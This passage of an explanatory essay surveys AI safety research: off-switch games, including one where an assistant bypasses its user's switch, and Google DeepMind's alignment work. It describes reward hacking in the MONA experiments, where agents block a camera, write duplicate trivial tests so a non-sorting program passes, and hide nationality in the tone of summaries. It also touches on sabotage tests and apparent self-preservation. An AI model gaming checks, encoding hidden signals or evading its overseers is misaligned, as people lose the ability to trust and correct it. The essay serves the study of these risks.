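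where π′(U) is how sharply her chance of agreeing rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the value of her knowledge. It grows with the robot's uncertainty, and it shrinks if her choices have little to do with U. The second is the loss the robot would expect if she overruled it at random. The robot should wait only when the first term is larger.

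A very uncertain robot would always ask a human, but it would have little idea which action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot does the most good when its uncertainty matches its evidence. Extra uncertainty does more harm when the robot has more actions to choose from, so it may be harder to preserve the incentive to defer in systems that make complicated decisions.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017), one of the first replies, extended the model to other kinds of human error and drew attention to the same balance between too much certainty and too little. Tom Everitt of DeepMind was a co-author, so DeepMind's safety researchers were already working on the off-switch game three years before Shah arrived from Berkeley.

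Neth questions more basic assumptions of the result, that the robot maximises expected value and is certain it will revise its beliefs correctly. A machine designed to give extra weight to the worst case might avoid information because the information could mislead it. Revising beliefs exactly is also too hard to compute in general, so a sensible machine would give some probability to getting it wrong. It should then sometimes turn down free information, including an answer from Alice. Neth doubts that present AI systems follow such decision rules, which makes it harder to apply either his objections or the original theorem to a language model. He had presented the paper at CHAI's annual workshop.

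### When each side sees only part of the situation

The original game also assumes that the robot has no information that the person lacks. But a capable AI is likely to know things its user does not, because it can read faster and use more sensors. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Emmons, Russell and three co-authors dropped the assumption and proved that such an AI can have a reason to bypass the off switch even if it shares the person's goals and she always reasons perfectly.

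In their main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has obtained some code, which is either legacy code for version 1.0 or modern code for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0.

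| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, which is why that mistake costs so much. Legacy code on the newer system fails harmlessly.

Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code. Someone with version 1.0 should refuse, since the code would be worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 to her on average. Someone with version 2.0 should agree, since it would be worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2. Averaged over all four cases, this policy is worth 1.

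The two can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The average is now (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and no other pair of policies does as well. The assistant bypasses her half the time, and she benefits from this on average.

If the assistant could tell her which code it had, the problem would disappear. She would run the code only when it matched her system, and the average would rise to (3 + 0 + 0 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI able to communicate everything it has observed can always defer without loss. But they also construct games with limited communication in which letting the AI send one more possible message makes it defer much less.

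Giving the person more information can have the same effect. In another version of the example, she has version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or B.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +1 | −5 |
| **Version 1.1** | −2 | +3 |
| **Version 2.0** | +3 | +3 |

If she can see only the first digit of her version number, the best policy is for the assistant always to ask, which is worth 1. If she can see the whole number, the assistant should run type A without asking and ask only about type B, which is worth 4/3. Seeing the whole number lets her recognise the one combination that would crash her computer, but only if she can infer from being asked that the code is type B. She couldn't infer this if the assistant also asked about type A, so the assistant asks less often when she knows more.

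The AI can always defer to a person who knows everything relevant that it knows, as in the original game. It never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that the person knows. The guarantee is therefore weakest for an AI that knows both the situation and the person very well, which is the sort of AI people would most want to be able to switch off.

Garber and colleagues argue that bypassing the switch may be harmful here even though it gives the person a better result on average, because the payoffs may leave out some of what she cares about. She might value being asked, for example, or the designers might have got the numbers wrong. An AI that maximises the payoffs would then avoid her oversight to pursue an incomplete objective, which is the danger Russell had wanted to remove.

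The new result has limits too. The game lasts for one round, asking carries no penalty, and Garber and colleagues chose the payoffs to produce the effect. They leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

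## What the DeepMind team works on in 2026 and where it came from

Assistance games play little part in the current work of the AGI Safety and Alignment Team at Google DeepMind. Two reports, published almost two years apart, summarize what the team does instead. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) covers 2023 and the first part of 2024, and *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) covers the time since. Sebastian Farquhar, who worked on both, is a researcher on the team.

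### The turn to production

In August 2024 the team had between 30 and 50 people, depending on who is counted. It had nearly doubled since the start of 2023, growing by 39% that year and by another 37% so far in 2024. The 2026 report gives no headcount. In December 2025 Shah told Wiblin that DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI, so growth may have slowed.

The earlier report also helps date some arrivals from Berkeley, because Shah and colleagues already counted Emmons, Lindner and Turner among the team's researchers. Emmons must therefore have moved before November 2024, although he still gave CHAI as his affiliation on a paper that month.

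By 2026, Shah and Farquhar described the team as "fully in the midgame", with more of its effort going into changing the models Google releases.

| Area | August 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training of current models | Mainly the job of a separate Gemini Safety team | A new area called deep alignment |
| Interpretability | Sparse autoencoders | Practical problems, including misuse of Gemini |
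| Amplified oversight | Theory and first tests of debate | Mostly experiments on debate, not yet published |
| Alignment evaluations | Not a separate area | Tests for sabotage by AI models |
| Frontier safety | Largely the team's own work | Shared by many teams across Google |
| Causal work | Incentives, and how to detect agents | What one can learn about an agent's beliefs and goals |

The team's work has changed most in the training of current models. The team used to prefer conceptual approaches that might scale to superintelligent systems. It avoided Gemini's immediate problems, which took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. Shah and Farquhar give three reasons for the change. The first systems that could greatly speed up AI research will probably be similar enough to current models for solutions to carry over. Some features of today's models may also persist in later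 ones. Finally, if progress is very fast, a Gemini model could soon be doing AI research itself, so its alignment would matter.

The change is only partial. In the same month, Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, told applicants that the team still focuses on much more capable future systems, which they saw as a difference from Anthropic and OpenAI. Farquhar and Shah usually have in mind a system of roughly human intelligence that speeds up progress through other advantages, such as working faster. They admitted this focus had probably made the team late to some useful work on current models.

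### Where each area came from

The work on Gemini's training starts from standard methods, including supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. The team has studied how this stage shapes Gemini's safety and why simple ways of filtering the examples fail. Dragan traced RLHF back to Berkeley, but the team's general plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), instead cites a 2017 paper by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, Leike and Legg. Dragan is also an author of the plan.

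Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. In 2024 the team relied on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, in the hope that people can understand each one. Other groups had developed the method, but Shah and colleagues believed they were the first to scale it to a language model with over a billion parameters and test it rigorously. The autoencoders then did badly on most of the practical tasks they tried, so the team moved most of its effort elsewhere. It now starts with a problem and asks whether looking inside the model helps. In one case, the researchers found that ambiguous instructions explained why a model seemed to be trying to preserve itself.

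Amplified oversight means helping people judge work that they could not judge unaided. The team's main method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed at OpenAI in 2018. Irving later led DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team, and he probably brought the idea with him from OpenAI, not Berkeley.

Debate has a known weakness. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into, say, a hundred hard claims, one of them false, without either side knowing which. An opponent who has to attack one claim will pick the false one only 1% of the time. In a newer version from DeepMind, the opponent instead estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The dishonest debater must then say which estimate is unreasonable, but can't, because neither debater knows which claim is false.

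The experiments have been less encouraging than the theory. Shah and colleagues found that weak AI judges did no better with a debate than without one when the debaters had no information that the judges lacked. They also found only limited evidence that stronger debaters made judges much more accurate. They thought the arguments were quite good and the judges were the problem.

The team's evaluations combine its own ideas with other people's. Gram, its system for testing whether models tend to sabotage their users' work, builds on Anthropic's auditing tool Petri. The team also found that Gemini sometimes behaved worse when it recognised a test, because it treated it as a test of strategy.

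Frontier safety deals with severe risks from the most capable models, such as help with cyberattacks. Shah and colleagues wrote that Google's Frontier Safety Framework broadly follows the same approach as Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, which tie precautions to what a model can do. The team had already published work on testing for dangerous capabilities. The team says a later version of the framework was the first from any company to include a section on misalignment. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) credit the outside organisations Apollo and Redwood Research with advice on that section.

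The causal work has the clearest roots in DeepMind, where Everitt was studying agents' incentives before Shah arrived. The team has since proved that any generally competent agent must have learned a model of its world, and that one can recover this model from the agent's behaviour. Recovering the model resembles inverse reinforcement learning, but it yields the agent's beliefs instead of its reward. It also doesn't need to assume that the agent is highly rational, an assumption that troubled Shah at Berkeley.

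The team also works on monitoring AI systems and limiting the harm a misaligned one could do. Shah told Wiblin that Redwood Research had influenced his thinking on this.

None of these areas began at CHAI. Berkeley could still have influenced them through Shah. In early 2025 he guessed that his views drove about half of the team's priorities, though he called the number completely made up. But he had moved away from CHAI's main ideas before he left Berkeley.

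### Reward hacks that take several steps

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), one of the team's projects, proposes a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Two of the paper's authors had worked at CHAI. The method addresses reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in a way its designers would not want. Some hacks need several steps, none of which would earn the reward alone. These can be hard to catch, because an early step may interfere with the evidence people use to judge the later ones.

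In the simplest experiment, an agent on a small grid is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera pointed at the hole ends the game when it detects a box going in. Each box in the hole adds 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01. There are two boxes, so the agent can block the camera with one and then push both into the hole. Suppose the intended route takes 6 steps and the hack takes 20. The intended route scores 1 − 0.06 = 0.94, and the hack 2 − 0.20 = 1.80.

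At each step t, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises

r(sₜ, aₜ) + E[γ r(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + γ² r(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + …]

which is the reward now plus the rewards the agent can expect later, with γ discounting the later ones. The expected reward for the second box makes it worthwhile to block the camera. MONA drops the later rewards and maximises

rᴵ(sₜ, aₜ) + rᴬ(sₜ, aₜ)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. Blocking the camera costs 0.01 at once, and an overseer who wants one box in the hole has no reason to approve of it. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps make sense to the overseer.

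In the experiment, agents trained with MONA pushed in one box, while agents that learned from rewards further ahead blocked the camera. Training with MONA even corrected an agent that had started out blocking the camera every time. The test favored MONA, though, because the approval came from a program that could already do the task properly. When Farquhar and colleagues made the approval less accurate, the agent had to learn from rewards further ahead to do well.

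In a second experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program. The program earned up to 1 point, depending on the share of those tests it passed. Each character of code reduced the score by 0.002 points. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem.

After about 500 training steps, the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning had found the loophole. When the problem was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed all ten tests. The program was also eight characters shorter than one that sorted the list, which saved another 0.016 points.

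The model trained with MONA received the same kinds of reward, but its reward for the program could not affect how it learned to write tests. It wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, MONA scored lower on the reward used in training but did better on a separate set of good tests. The researchers told the model to act as a "bad programmer" because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve. They thought this probably affected its learning in subtle ways, so the result may not carry over to normal training.

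### What the overseer may look at

MONA works only if the overseer judges an action by its likely effects, without waiting for the real ones. A third experiment shows why, using a model that summarised loan applications and then accepted or rejected each one from its summary alone. The model lost points if it mentioned the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that relied on cash flow could average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

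MONA scored about 0.4. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher because the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. The researchers then had a fixed copy of the model decide each application from the summary, and used the result as MONA's approval instead. The hack returned because the model being trained learned to influence the copy through tone.

MONA will almost always earn less reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, because it rules out good plans that people don't understand along with bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, a move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder and that an overseer would probably not have approved. They prove that MONA can still do at least as well as copying an expert, if the approval reflects how well the expert would do after each action. The researchers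 do not recommend MONA for current systems, since people can still detect and correct most reward hacking. It also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as writing a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer.

### MONA's debt to reward learning

Of MONA's seven authors, Shah and his Deep RLSP co-author Lindner have a known tie to CHAI. Shah planned the project with Farquhar, and Lindner led the theory and ran the programming experiment. Farquhar has a doctorate from Oxford, and Ian Goodfellow has one from Montreal. Vikrant Varma, David Elson and Caleb Biddulph have no confirmed connection with Berkeley.

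Developers could use reward learning to supply the overseer's approval, by fitting a model to people's feedback as in DeepMind's 2018 plan for reward modelling. Farquhar and colleagues cite that plan, along with research, some of it co-written by Dragan, suggesting that people's feedback often already includes a judgement about what will help later.

The idea of ignoring later rewards has other sources. In 2014, Christiano proposed that agents should seek approval for their actions instead of pursuing outcomes. DeepMind itself contributed Uesato's method for preventing tampering and Everitt's diagrams of incentives. The authors used the diagrams to prove that an agent choosing an action under MONA has no incentive to control what happens after that step. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the action itself.

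Fisac, who left CHAI in the same year as Shah, has helped develop almost the opposite method. He and his colleagues have people rate an AI system's advice after seeing a simulation of its consequences, so advice that only sounds good gets lower ratings. This addresses one-step hacks, but Farquhar and colleagues object that feedback based on consequences encourages multi-step hacks, as it did in the loan experiment.

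### Looking for CHAI in DeepMind's plan

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which appeared in April 2025, does not mention assistance games in its extended abstract or introduction. One would expect to find CHAI's programme in this paper if it had moved to DeepMind, since at least five of the 30 authors (Shah, Dragan, Emmons, Lindner and Turner) had worked at CHAI. The introduction cites Russell for the claim that AI could raise living standards.

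The plan relies more on a distinction that DeepMind's Alignment Team was already using in 2022. Shah and colleagues divide the sources of misalignment into specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation. Amplified oversight is meant to reduce specification gaming by giving the system better feedback. To reduce goal misgeneralisation, they want to train systems on a wider range of situations, especially ones that cause failures.

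In the plan, Shah and colleagues want models that can tell when they are unsure, partly so that developers know which situations to add to the training. Russell's proposal uses uncertainty differently, as a reason for a machine to defer to people. A model could be good at telling when it is unsure and still have no reason to let anyone switch it off.

Some smaller suggestions are closer to Berkeley's ideas. Developers could train an assistant to check with the user before taking an important and irreversible action, and to pause if the user is unexpectedly unhappy. Russell's machine would do these things because it was unsure of its objective, whereas DeepMind's would do them because its training encouraged them. As a fallback, Shah and colleagues suggest that if human judges turn out to have systematic biases, developers could model the biases and correct for them. Shah tried something similar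 early in his time at CHAI.

The authors made these choices partly because they think it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030. They therefore prefer safety measures that fit easily into current training methods. They acknowledge that other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time. Assistance games are probably among these approaches, because they would change what developers train a system to do.

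Researchers at Berkeley have continued to work on assistance games. *AssistanceZero* (2025), whose authors include Russell and Dragan, came out in the same month as DeepMind's plan. The researchers argue that RLHF can give an assistant a reason to deceive its raters. An assistance game removes that reason, because the assistant's reward depends on what the person really wants. They used a Minecraft building task to show that an algorithm can solve complex assistance games, but called the approach "poorly studied" as a way to train assistants. The approach also requires a model of how people respond to the assistant, and earlier models could differ a lot from real behaviour.

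Dragan therefore worked on assistance games at Berkeley while she led safety and alignment at DeepMind. She may see them as longer-term research. Several people moved from CHAI to DeepMind without taking CHAI's central programme with them.

### How much warning there will be

Russell's objection to current AI development goes beyond its use of fixed objectives. In October 2025 he signed a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe.

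Six weeks later, Shah gave Wiblin a more hopeful view. He thought researchers could study current problems, predict those of the next few models, perhaps over the next year, and fix them with fairly normal machine learning research. He expected capabilities to keep growing smoothly as computing power and labour increased. He noted that developers were then training models on tasks that lasted a week at most. It seemed more natural to him for such models to learn to grab short-term reward than to form long-term ambitions.

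In the 2025 plan, Shah and colleagues reject "observe and mitigate", or waiting for a harm to appear before addressing it, for severe harms because the first one could do too much damage. They want to prepare for capabilities that could plausibly arise over the next several generations of models and leave more distant ones for later.

The main disagreement is about how much warning people will get. If dangerous behaviour first appears in weak systems that people can still correct, Shah's approach has a good chance of fixing problems as they arise. But if a system behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist correction, fixing the visible problems will not be enough. Shah accepted that there is some risk when systems first become able to take over. Wiblin pressed him on why success with current models should be much evidence about superhuman ones, which seems to be the most serious difficulty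 for Shah's view.

Shah said that a model like Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from following instructions to speaking several languages, and that a change that improves safety can unexpectedly harm something else. This is a practical difficulty for his approach, which needs companies to fix problems quickly as well as notice them. When Wiblin asked whether developers would therefore struggle to respond quickly to a new danger, Shah partly agreed. He said that they can change filters outside the model more easily, but that filters will not solve every problem.

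*The Specification Trap* (2025) treats Russell's alternative as the strongest attempt of its kind to keep a machine's values open to correction. But it objects that the machine assumes a person has a utility function, meaning a numerical ranking of outcomes, and is unsure only which one. If people's values do not have that form, learning more about their preferences will not correct the mistake. Russell's alternative is also much further from practical use than the methods in DeepMind's plan.

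Shah does share some of the worry about institutions. If AI greatly speeds up research, he expects safety research to benefit about as much as other AI research, but doubts governance will. He said speeding up governance was one of two things he would work on if he had to change careers.

### Implementers and outside researchers

Shah told Wiblin that because Gemini is so difficult to change, his team now had enough ideas but too few people to implement them. It needed more people who "just want to do the obvious thing and land it" and fewer who wanted to find the best possible solution and write a paper about it. The work involved more software engineering than a year or two earlier, although research skills still mattered for testing whether a change worked.

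Farquhar and Shah now allow AI coding agents in all engineering interviews and expect most applicants who choose not to use them to fail. They no longer insist on London and are flexible about location, though they think most people will be most productive there or in San Francisco.

The team often helps outside researchers with work that does not need access to a company's models. Its members advised on more than 70 pieces of external work in the two years to July 2026. Farquhar and Shah see this advising partly as an investment in the field. Many of the researchers the team advised now work full-time on safety, some at DeepMind and others at places such as Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute.

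The team also publishes its reports and job advertisements on a research blog. The blog has much more about DeepMind's work than the Alignment Newsletter did, but it does not cover the whole field.

Shah suggests that outsiders who want an AI company to use their research treat the company as "apathetic" instead of hostile, because it cares about safety but can make only a few changes at a time. He says they should explain exactly what the company needs to do and why this will not harm anything else it cares about. That is hard for outsiders, who cannot see most of the hundred requirements a change might violate.
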